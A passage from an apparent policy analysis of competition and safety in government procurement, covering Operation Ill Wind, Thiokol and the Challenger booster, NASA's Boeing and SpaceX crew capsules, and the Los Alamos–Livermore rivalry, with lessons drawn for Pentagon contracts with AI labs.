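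Some suppliers in this period did break the law. *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy* (Burnett and Kovacic, 1989) describes Operation Ill Wind, a federal investigation, begun in 1986, of corruption in weapons buying. Hazeltine, an electronics company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the Pentagon and agreed to pay almost $2 million. A court convicted two executives at Teledyne, another contractor, of conspiracy and wire fraud in a case that involved bribing a Navy official. By May 1989 prosecutors had won guilty pleas or convictions against two companies and 14 people.

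These crimes mostly involved improper dealings with officials, so they are not direct evidence that rival companies fixed prices. Burnett and Kovacic also mention preliminary accounts that contractors had responded to the new competition rules by rigging bids and dividing up contracts, but they treat this only as a possibility. Some observers thought tougher competition had encouraged the corruption by pushing companies to hire consultants who could get inside information about the Pentagon's buying plans.

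Contractors can also cooperate openly. In a teaming arrangement, two or more companies bid together, either as partners or as a lead contractor with subcontractors. For the fighter that became the F-22, five companies formed two competing teams, according to Gansler and colleagues. Teaming gives members access to each other's skills, and the Pentagon could later ask former teammates to compete for production. But teaming also reduced the number of potential bidders for the fighter from five to two.

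A joint venture can remove competition altogether. Wydler and colleagues give the example of sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines. The Navy had bought these from several sources since the 1980s. In 2012 it awarded a contract for more than 50,000 of them to ERAPSCO, a joint venture between two suppliers, Sparton and Ultra Electronics. The arrangement was public, but it left the Navy with one bidder when it might have had two.

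### Would suppliers sure of a share also take less care?

None of the savings studies measured how careful suppliers were about safety, so any effect on safety must be inferred from how suppliers set prices. In the worked example, a company earns a profit of 10 at a price of 110 whether it produces half the order or all of it. It would gain nothing by winning its rival's half, so it has no reason to spend money on safety to win it. Both companies could then take only the least care that the buyer would accept.

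Sharing the work could also protect safety that the buyer cannot see. Under winner-take-all bidding at a price of 100, neither company makes a profit. If one secretly saves 3 by skipping tests, it can bid 97 and win, and its rival must then skip tests too or lose the work. At a shared price of 110, a company that runs the tests can stay in business. It could still skip them and keep the money, as Hart and colleagues' theory predicts, but its rival would not be forcing it to. A guaranteed share should therefore reduce the pressure to cut safety that buyers cannot see, though it should also weaken competition on visible safety.

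The Tomahawk suggests that suppliers with guaranteed shares can still improve quality. Gansler and colleagues report that the missile's reliability rose from about 80% to 97% as a result of the competition. But the guaranteed shares were only part of the arrangement. Each company had also promised a warranty on its missiles, and 40% of the work was normally open to competition. As with prices, nobody knows how reliable the missile would have become with one maker. The buyer could also measure reliability by firing missiles.

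Cost-cutting may have affected quality in ways that were harder to measure. At one factory that Birkler and Large visited, a programme without competition had 30 support engineers, while a comparable competitive programme had 3. They cite this as an example of competition making managers more efficient, and it may well be one, but a buyer would find it hard to tell whether the other 27 engineers were unnecessary or were catching faults before they reached the finished product.

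The Pentagon's AI contracts do not seem to guarantee any lab a share of later work, so the labs have less reason to be complacent than the missile makers had. That could change if the department promised each lab a minimum amount of work to keep several of them on its networks. If Boger and colleagues are right about busy suppliers, a lab with plenty of commercial customers may also not try very hard to compete for defence work on price or safety.

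The department would probably also find it hard to make labs share safety methods. A lab whose methods revealed how its best model works would have good reason to withhold them, much as Litton had with its gyroscope. It might share more readily if it received something useful in return, as General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas did, or if it earned a fee whenever a rival used its method, as Williams did with its engine.

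A buyer can guarantee suppliers a share of the work and still give them a reason to compete. According to GAO, the Navy ordered equal quantities from each pair of suppliers for seven parts of the Trident missile, but paid a rate of profit about 10% higher to the supplier with the lower total price. A buyer could use the same method to reward the supplier with the better safety record, but only for kinds of safety it can measure.

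## The Challenger booster: a sole supplier facing replacement

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two solid rocket boosters through a joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol was the sole supplier of the shuttle's solid rocket motors. The evening before the launch, the company advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, then withdrew the advice after NASA officials objected. Thiokol was negotiating its next contract at the time, and a week earlier NASA had announced a plan to bring in a second supplier. People still disagree about whether the negotiations and the plan influenced the company's managers.

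### Thiokol's position in January 1986

Thiokol won the booster contract in November 1973 against three competitors. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* notes that NASA's selection board cared most about cost. The board's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of the four on design, development and verification.

NASA then bought the motors in batches. In December 1982 it ordered 46, including the one that later failed. *NASA's Shuttle Booster Rocket Motor Procurement* (Socolar, 1986), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, says that in January 1986 NASA was negotiating for another 120 to 180. The testimony gives no price for the new batch. The previous batch was worth about $627 million, and at the same price per motor the new one would have cost between $1.6 billion and $2.5 billion. This rough estimate is probably a little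 high, because the $627 million included some materials for later motors.

NASA had considered a second source since 1974. In 1979 it had Thiokol prepare technical data for a competition, but it never found the money to hold one. Other manufacturers revived the idea in early 1984 by telling NASA they could save it millions of dollars. NASA's own analysis found no clear saving, but the agency decided to go ahead so that more factories could make large motors. On 21 January 1986 it sent its terms to four interested companies.

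Those terms protected Thiokol for years. The new supplier would start deliveries only as Thiokol finished the batch it was then negotiating. At NASA's planned rate of 48 motors a year, that batch would have lasted between two and a half and almost four years. Thiokol would also get at least half of the following batch. The new supplier was sure of only 40 motors and would have to pay for its own qualification tests, which the four companies expected to cost between $52 million and $101 million. The companies told GAO they had serious concerns about bidding on these terms. Thiokol therefore faced a real but distant threat of replacement, and had more to lose in the short term from the talks over its next batch.

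### What the contract rewarded

NASA reimbursed Thiokol's costs and paid it a fee. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) describes how the fee for the 1982 batch could rise or fall.

| What happened | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Costs came in $1 million below target | Up $600,000, within a limit |
| Costs came in $1 million above target | Down by up to $400,000 |
| Every motor flew successfully | Up 12.5%, in three stages |
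| A motor failure cost lives or a shuttle | Down $10 million |
| Thiokol warned of a safety problem | No payment listed |

Before the accident, Thiokol had earned $6.9 million for keeping costs down and $2.4 million for successful motors. While it was below its cost target, an extra $1 million test would have reduced its fee by $600,000 unless NASA agreed to raise the target. The success bonus depended on whether the motors worked in flight, not on the condition of their seals afterwards. If the motors flew in the order Thiokol delivered them, at least two of the seven pairs that earned the $2.4 million were from 1985 flights on which hot gas got past an O-ring.

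Thiokol could still earn money from a safety problem once NASA agreed to fix it. Even before the accident, NASA was paying the company's costs plus a fee for work on redesigning the joint. But GAO lists no reward for finding a problem or advising against a launch.

GAO does not mention a deduction for delaying a launch either, so any penalty for delay would have come through NASA's later decisions about whom to hire. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA's contract incentives mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule goals and did too little to promote safety and quality.

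The $10 million penalty was about 12% of the largest fee Thiokol could earn. If its managers had put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, the penalty would have justified spending at most $100,000 to avoid it. NASA would also have had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications, which Thiokol could have disputed.

NASA and Thiokol settled in February 1987. Thiokol accepted a "voluntary" $10 million fee cut, and NASA agreed not to reach a formal conclusion that the company was responsible. Thiokol also did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee, which would have been about $58 million at the rate it earned before the accident. Even so, the settlement raised the contract's maximum fee from $84.4 million to $86 million, because NASA was paying for more work overall.

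### The evening of 27 January

At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah met to discuss the forecast for Florida, where the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. When a motor ignites, an O-ring has a fraction of a second to move into place and seal the joint. Cold makes the rubber harder and slower to move. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

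Thiokol raised its concern in a short call at 5:45 p.m. with officials from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract. Judson Lovingood thought the company was recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that the worst leak of soot past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he had no data to quantify the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported him.

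George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before a flight, after 24 successful flights without it. He also asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April, though he later testified that he did not think the people in Utah had heard the question.

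Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason, Lund and Kilminster, made the final decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

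At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. He reasoned that an O-ring could survive three times the worst damage seen so far, and that the second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers, called his silence "my biggest regret" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026).

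Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned the shuttle programme's manager that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed and found no evidence that telling those officials would have changed the outcome.

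### Commercial pressure or routine acceptance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". That finding does not mention the second-source plan. When the commission asked Boisjoly where the pressure had come from, he cited what NASA officials had said on the call.

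Russell was more specific, telling the newspaper that Thiokol was under great pressure, partly because NASA was likely to seek competing suppliers, and that it had "a very, very strong desire to please our customer". But he was speaking 40 years later, and he was not one of the four managers who made the decision. Kilminster, who was one of the four, acknowledged pressure from NASA but did not want to say it had made him change his mind. GAO noted that Thiokol might have claimed in a lawsuit that NASA had put it under "economic duress", since the two were negotiating a contract at the time. Because they settled, no court considered the argument.

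The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, because each flight with damage came back safely. She called this the "normalization of deviance". On this view, the managers did not knowingly trade safety for money. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) contrasts her book with McDonald's memoir, an insider's account from Thiokol.

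Good evidence supports the process Vaughan describes. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's own history of Marshall, records that engineers first found a scorched O-ring in a joint between motor segments in November 1981. On a flight in February 1984, gas eroded 0.05 inches of a quarter-inch-thick ring. NASA's original standard had allowed no such erosion. Marshall approved the next flight anyway, because engineers had calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in a laboratory test.

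The damage also became more common after engineers raised the air pressure they used to check the seals. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. As the test pressure rose in two steps, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Nobody did the simple statistical analysis that would have shown the connection. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's engineers warned that low temperatures could make the joints seal more slowly, but still called them "acceptable for flight".

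NASA has an obvious interest in defending its managers, and its written history argues that the Rogers Commission dismissed their account. But the House Committee on Science and Technology, which had less reason to defend them, also blamed years of poor technical decisions by both NASA and Thiokol.

People who had no contract to lose can help separate the two explanations. Marshall's managers did not work for Thiokol, but they also thought the joints were safe enough. Hardy testified that the advisers he consulted during the break agreed with him. This supports Vaughan, although NASA staff were under a different kind of pressure. The agency was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the House Committee on Science and Technology found that this had directly contributed to unsafe launches.

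The timing is weaker evidence of whether the threat of replacement influenced Thiokol. NASA and Thiokol were accepting damaged O-rings long before the second-source announcement of 21 January 1986, but NASA had been considering a second source, on and off, since 1974. It would be more useful to compare earlier launch decisions and see whether Thiokol stood by its objections more often when it had no contract to negotiate.

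Vaughan's explanation accounts well for NASA's surprise at the objection, but less well for why Thiokol's managers opposed the launch and then supported it half an hour later. Mason testified that during the break they had considered tests in which O-rings with large cuts still sealed. Lund said that Marshall had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do. Neither explanation requires a threat to the contract.

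Notes from the private discussion, or company papers linking the launch to the negotiations, could show what the managers were worried about. But the phone line was on mute during the discussion, and the House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA often kept no record of important meetings before a launch.

The two explanations can both be true. Thiokol had far more to lose from a disaster than from a delay, so managers who expected a disaster would have had a strong commercial reason to refuse. A wish to please NASA could change their decision only if they thought the danger was small, and years of safe flights with damaged rings had given them reason to think so. The evidence is strong that accepting damage had become routine and fairly strong that Thiokol gave way to please its customer. The evidence that the second-source plan itself mattered is much weaker and rests largely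 on Russell's recollection.

### What the threat of replacement did to warnings

Thiokol did tell NASA about the danger, even though it might soon have a rival. If the threat of replacement mattered that night, it probably affected whether managers stood by the warning once NASA objected. NASA had no other source of motors, and Hardy had said he would not overrule the company, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. A sole supplier usually has bargaining power, as Anthropic did while Claude was the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Thiokol still gave way, perhaps because it would need NASA's goodwill in later negotiations.

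Socolar thought the lack of competition was the greater problem. He told Congress that a sole supplier may have too little incentive to find and correct faults, and that the chance of winning or losing a contract provides that incentive. Thiokol's record supports him. In 1984 NASA inspectors found 23 contract breaches at its plant, 15 of which had been reported in earlier inspections. The number rose to 33 the next year. The company had also removed three required government inspections of the O-rings from its plans without permission, though NASA thought a defect in the rings was unlikely to have caused the accident.

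A rival company, Hercules, had designed a possible fix for the joint. In 1982 NASA chose Hercules to develop a lighter motor case as Thiokol's subcontractor, partly because its design included a steel lip that stopped the joint from opening under pressure. A Marshall engineer remembered strong opposition to the idea, especially from Thiokol's engineers. Marshall considered adding the lip to the existing steel motors but decided to wait for test results, and Challenger flew without it. Hercules was later one of the four companies interested in becoming the second source.

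Competition also made it harder to share knowledge after the accident. Marshall set up a group of outside advisers on the redesign but left out the other major motor manufacturers, the companies best able to spot a mistake in the new joint, because Thiokol did not want potential competitors involved. A separate review panel did ask three of those manufacturers for ideas. NASA continued to plan for competition, and GAO (1989) reported that NASA would open the first contract for a new, advanced motor to all bidders.

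A rival could therefore have given Thiokol more reason to fix faults that inspectors could see, but less reason to insist on a warning it could not prove. The second effect is most likely when a delay would annoy the customer and the supplier gains nothing by giving a warning. The Pentagon asks labs to forecast risks under its AI agreements, but a lab that found a flaw in its own model could still face much the same choice as Thiokol's managers did.

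## NASA's two crew capsules

NASA had only one maker of booster motors when it lost Challenger. When it later needed new spacecraft to take astronauts to the International Space Station, it hired two companies, Boeing and SpaceX, to design and run their own capsules. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's capsule, Starliner, during its first crewed flight, and NASA brought the astronauts home in SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Having two suppliers let NASA act on its doubts about Starliner's safety. But NASA's investigators later found that the agency had also accepted more risk because it wanted to keep Boeing as a second supplier.

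### Fixed prices and milestone payments

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could get astronauts to the space station only by buying seats on Russia's Soyuz capsule, at prices that rose to about $86 million each. NASA had already begun paying US companies to work on alternatives, under other transaction agreements like those the Pentagon later used with the AI labs. In 2014 it gave full contracts to Boeing and SpaceX. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA wanted two different systems so that one would be available if the other was late or grounded.

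Each company's contract set fixed prices for development, test flights and six missions. Most of the figures below come from *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Part for development and test flights | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
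| Estimated price per seat | $90 million | $55 million |
| Time needed to prepare a mission | 32 months | 24 months |
| Extra studies ordered by May 2019 | $32 million | $49 million |
| Year certified to carry crews | Not yet certified | 2020 |
| Regular crew missions flown by June 2026 | 0 | 12 |

NASA pays when a company reaches a milestone, such as a readiness review, a launch or a successful mission. It can pay up to 75% of a mission's price before launch. The contracts barred payments for later missions until a company had passed a review of its design. NASA adopted this rule after auditors criticised it for paying large sums to cargo companies that had not yet shown they could deliver, but in 2018 it waived the rule for the third mission.

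### Certification as a safety gate

Neither company can fly regular crew missions until NASA certifies its capsule and rocket. Both companies had to meet the same requirements, which NASA published in December 2011. These requirements draw on the standards NASA used for its own spacecraft and cover everything from design to recovering the crew after landing. Each company must pass a design review and a readiness review before its first test flight with astronauts, and a final review after that flight.

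NASA also required each company to show that its estimated chance of losing a crew on a mission was no higher than 1 in 270. NASA could hardly check a number that small from flight experience. If a capsule's true risk were 1 in 50, more than five times the limit, it would still have a 78% chance of completing 12 missions safely (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). NASA therefore had to judge the risk from tests and calculations, and the companies were responsible for producing most of this evidence.

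NASA had some ways to check evidence about a spacecraft it had not designed. It could require a company to run more tests, and each contract set aside up to $150 million for special studies, such as extra parachute trials. But it also let both companies postpone demonstrating some features they had planned to show on uncrewed flights. NASA's Office of Inspector General warned in 2019 that this could raise the risk of a serious failure.

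NASA checked Boeing less closely than it could have. In its June 2026 report, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA's Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space and its use of parts that had flown before. The contract gave NASA limited rights to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training, but NASA did not use them, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred in the simulator. An agency that certified AI models mainly from the labs' own test results could easily make the same mistake with a lab it trusted.

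### How the two companies performed

Both companies had promised capsules by 2017, and both had serious failures in testing. SpaceX had intended to land its capsule with engines and use parachutes only as a backup, so it made the parachutes from light materials. It later decided to rely on them because qualifying the engines for landing would have taken too much work. In an April 2019 drop test, three parachutes failed and the test sled was lost. NASA demanded more tests, and SpaceX obtained an improved parachute system that August and tested it 15 times within a few months. NASA certified it the next year. The certification requirement seems to have worked here, since SpaceX fixed a dangerous fault before anyone flew.

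Boeing's troubles lasted longer. In June 2018, faulty valves caused fuel leaks and a fire during a test of the engines that would carry a crew away from a failing rocket. The repairs delayed the next test of that system by a year, and in that test only two of the capsule's three parachutes opened. Boeing said two were enough for a safe landing.

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. A timing error made it fire its thrusters too much and enter the wrong orbit, and ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). It never reached the station. Before the second attempt, in August 2021, 13 of the capsule's 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the whole service module, the section that holds the main propulsion system. Starliner flew again in May 2022 and reached the station, but three more thrusters failed on the way.

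NASA and Boeing investigated these faults but often stopped at the immediate cause, or accepted a fault as unexplained. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, told staff that some of the diagnoses had been wrong. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. NASA accepted this risk for the first crewed flight without resolving it, much as it had accepted damaged O-rings on the shuttle.

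### The 2024 flight and the decision to bring Starliner home empty

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a test flight of eight to 14 days. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, leaked in several places. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters in the service module failed. The crew temporarily could not fully control the capsule's movement or move it forward to dock. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

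Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that heat turned some of the oxidizer to vapour before it reached the thrusters and made Teflon seals in the valves swell and block the flow. The control system stopped using the thrusters because their pressure went outside the software's limits, though they did not physically break.

NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing, on the ground and in orbit, whether the thrusters would work on the way home. In August NASA decided that the thrusters were not reliable enough for a crewed return. Starliner landed in New Mexico without its crew in September, and Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station until a Crew Dragon brought them back in March 2025, 286 days after launch.

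Crew Dragon made it much easier to refuse the risk. Suppose the chance of losing the crew on Starliner is *p*, the loss would do harm *H*, and bringing the crew home another way costs *C*. NASA should leave Starliner empty if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

For instance, if *H* is 10,000 and another capsule is available at a cost of 50, NASA should refuse any risk above 0.5%. If the only alternative costs 500, it would accept a risk of up to 5%. In 2024 NASA's other option would have been Soyuz, and a new one takes about three years to build. NASA could have negotiated for seats on an existing Soyuz, but would have had far less control over when its astronauts came home.

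The flight back supported the decision to return Starliner without its crew. A thruster in the crew module failed during the descent, leaving only one other to control the same movement. The investigators found that losing that one as well would have killed a crew. Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived if they had been on board.

### How the wish for two suppliers affected NASA's judgement

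NASA set up an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight, and released the team's report a year later. The team named three root causes. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" at the start of the programme, so it knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing had not done enough engineering to make the capsule's systems work together, so the thrusters operated outside the range they had been qualified for. The programme had also accepted greater risk because of its culture of seeking two successful suppliers.

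Isaacman accepted this last finding. In a statement released with the report, he said NASA had let the goal of having two suppliers "influence engineering and operational decisions", especially during and immediately after the mission. Witnesses told the investigators that the programme's managers seemed to believe they could succeed only if Starliner launched. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the wish for two suppliers had at times overridden technical concerns.

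The influence continued while the crew was in orbit. Some staff felt they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before Challenger flew. Interviewees thought some managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said many staff believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

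Ordinary schedule pressure explains part of this. The programme had been within six months of a planned launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight, and the date kept slipping. A programme with one supplier would have been under that pressure too, probably more. But Crew Dragon had been carrying NASA's astronauts since 2020, so the station did not need Starliner in June 2024, and NASA could have waited until it understood the thruster failures. Its main reason for hurrying was to get the second capsule into service.

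The findings about culture come mostly from 66 interviews, and people who had lost an argument may have been harsh about the winners. Isaacman also had less reason than his predecessors to defend the programme, since he took office after the flight and had flown twice on Crew Dragon. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he arrived, and it criticises NASA's conduct as well as Boeing's. The wish for two suppliers also did not determine NASA's most important decision, since it brought the crew home on a SpaceX capsule.

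NASA's wish to keep two suppliers allowed Boeing to get more than its contract price. In 2016 NASA agreed to pay $287.2 million above the fixed prices for Boeing's third to sixth missions, partly to avoid an expected gap in flights and partly to make sure that Boeing continued as a second supplier. The NASA Office of Inspector General judged $187 million of this unnecessary. NASA had not asked SpaceX for a solution, although SpaceX had offered to prepare missions faster.

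### The classification of the flight and what others could learn from it

In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. This category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that costs at least $2 million or makes a spacecraft unexpectedly depart from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost of the Starliner flight at about 100 times that threshold, or $200 million, and stressed that he was not comparing it to the two shuttle disasters.

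NASA took 21 months to reach this classification. According to NASASpaceflight's account of Isaacman's letter, concern for the programme's reputation influenced the original decision not to declare a mishap, and the programme at first investigated itself. Ambiguous reporting rules were also to blame, according to the 2026 audit. The safety panel thought an early declaration would have helped by putting NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. The office that has to keep two suppliers in business has a reason to play down faults in either supplier's work, so someone else should probably decide how serious they are.

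Delay also makes it harder to learn from an accident. The investigators wanted a formal classification partly so that NASA would record the flight in its mishap databases. Other companies can learn much less than NASA, because the public version of the report blacks out many details of the leaks and thruster failures, partly at Boeing's direction. A rival building a similar valve would know that Boeing's seals had swollen, but not everything Boeing had learned about why.

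### Where Starliner stands now

Starliner has not carried anyone since 2024. According to NASA's (2026) update of 28 September, the next flight is now due in January 2027 and will carry cargo but no crew. It will test insulation, software changes and metal parts that draw heat away from the thrusters. In ground tests these measures lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F. Boeing is also redesigning the valves and plans to install the new ones before astronauts fly again.

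NASA hopes to launch that crewed flight in mid-2028 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026), 11 years after the original target for regular service. Isaacman has said the flight will not happen until engineers understand and correct the faults and the propulsion system is fully qualified.

NASA's reason for keeping Boeing has partly changed. NASA intends to retire the station in 2030, and SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon by then. Emily B expects the two companies' capsules to take turns only briefly before Starliner flies the station's last crews alone. NASA also wants a US capsule that can reach the private space stations it expects in the 2030s. Boeing could therefore go from second supplier to only supplier, which would make it much harder for NASA to turn down a Starliner flight over a safety doubt.

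Two suppliers can also share a weakness. NASA buys cargo flights from SpaceX and Northrop Grumman, but according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, both companies' cargo spacecraft now depend on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. A fault that grounded the rocket would stop cargo flights by both companies.

### Who pays for extra safety work

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier pays for any safety work needed to meet the requirements. NASA pays only if it changes the requirements or orders a special study. Boeing's extra costs passed $2 billion in 2025, and the company has absorbed most of them. At the prices in the table, six missions with four astronauts each would bring Boeing about $2.2 billion, only slightly more than the extra costs.

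A fixed-price contract protects the taxpayer but can discourage useful tests, because the company pays for them. Suppose a thruster test costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which Boeing would bear $30 million and NASA and the crew would bear $70 million. Boeing would lose $20 million by running the test, so it has a reason to argue that existing evidence is good enough. NASA could order the test as a special study, paying $50 million to prevent $70 million of expected harm to itself and the crew. By May 2019, NASA had used only about a fifth of the money available for such studies with Boeing, and a third with SpaceX.

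Certification gives a supplier a reason to spend its own money, because without it the supplier cannot earn anything from regular missions. That incentive weakens as the value of the remaining missions falls. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four, one of them a cargo flight, and made the last two optional. The three remaining crewed missions would be worth about $1.1 billion at the earlier prices. If Boeing expected to spend more than that on finishing and flying Starliner, it would do better to stop. In September 2026 NASA announced plans to use the options for the last two missions (Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026)), which gives Boeing more reason to complete the work.

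Fixed prices cannot fully explain Starliner's faults, because SpaceX had the same kind of contract, a smaller budget and much better results. SpaceX had already flown an earlier Dragon on 17 cargo missions by 2019, and it could expect to use the new design for cargo and private astronauts too, so money spent on safety would help it win other business. Reimbursing a supplier's costs does not guarantee care either, since NASA did this for Thiokol and the company still kept flying joints it knew were damaged.

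NASA's other fixed-price programmes have had similarly mixed results. The inspector general found that fixed prices had kept the cost of two lunar landers under control, with increases of 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin. But auditors were concerned that neither company had to test a full set of life-support systems and airlocks on its uncrewed flight, according to New Space Economy. For new spacesuits, they concluded that a fixed-price service contract was "fundamentally misaligned" with the risks of developing something new (Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*). A fixed price seems to suit a product whose difficulties the supplier can predict, and in 2014 Boeing could not yet predict Starliner's.

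NASA agreed to delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified, as the 2026 audit recommended (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). The recommendation, quoted in Zimmerman (2026), *NASA’s IG*, covers payments for the Starliner-3 mission. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid for flights that might never happen. Withholding payment gives Boeing a stronger reason to finish the safety work, but it also leaves the company to fund more of it. The threat to withhold payment is believable only if NASA is prepared to lose its second supplier.

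## Los Alamos and Livermore: rival weapons laboratories that check each other's work

Two US government laboratories design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. During the Cold War they competed to design new ones. Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, each has regularly used the other's data to check the other's warheads for faults. NASA's rival spacecraft makers share far less data. Los Alamos and Livermore can share because the government owns both sites and the designs they produce, whereas AI labs own their models.

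### Why the government founded a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller argued that the United States was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and lobbied for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, began to drop its opposition only after the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998).

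The commission could also set up a second weapons laboratory cheaply. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, explains that the physicist Ernest Lawrence was already using a former naval air station at Livermore for a giant particle accelerator. Young physicists from his Berkeley laboratory had also impressed officials with their measurements of a 1951 nuclear test. Two leading opponents of a second laboratory later testified that the site and the staff had helped change their minds. Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a planned budget of $600,000. Its role was mainly to support Los Alamos.

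The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a more ambitious purpose. Livermore was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos, partly so that the country would not depend on one group of designers and the same blind spots would not cause both laboratories' designs to fail.

Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, performed so badly that observers called them "fizzles". The commission kept funding the laboratory, which by 1954 had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million. Its designs began to work in 1955, and two years later the Navy chose the laboratory to develop the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. A private company with no sales and a series of failed prototypes might not have survived long enough to become a serious rival.

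### What the rivalry achieved and what it cost

The two weapons laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit these competitions with producing warheads small enough to fit on submarine missiles, a high explosive much less likely to go off by accident, and safer detonators.

The military did not always choose the safest option. Small size was a priority for the Navy's W88 warhead, and it still uses a conventional explosive, which releases more energy for its weight. Competition gave the military safer designs to choose from, but the military decided how much to prioritize safety.

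Designers could also learn reliably whether they were right. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and the government, as the customer, could see when a warhead failed. Competition between fighter engine makers had much the same advantage. Nobody can tell how well Los Alamos would have done without a rival. The National Academies' committee also relied heavily on its members' own experience and on what the laboratories' staff told it.

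The cost of duplication is hard to separate from the rest of Livermore's spending. Its budget rose from $55 million in 1958 to $896 million in 1988, but that money also paid for research on lasers, fusion and biology. An informal rule against duplicating each other's work influenced what the two laboratories chose to do, according to *Warhead politics*, a thesis by Sybil Francis. The National Academies thought the benefits of keeping two independent design teams probably outweighed the extra cost, but gave no figures.

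In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams each examined the Navy's W76 warhead in full, including its design, test history and inspections of weapons in service. The government later replaced this full duplication with smaller, less formal reviews, which people found less cumbersome.

### Why the two could share their work

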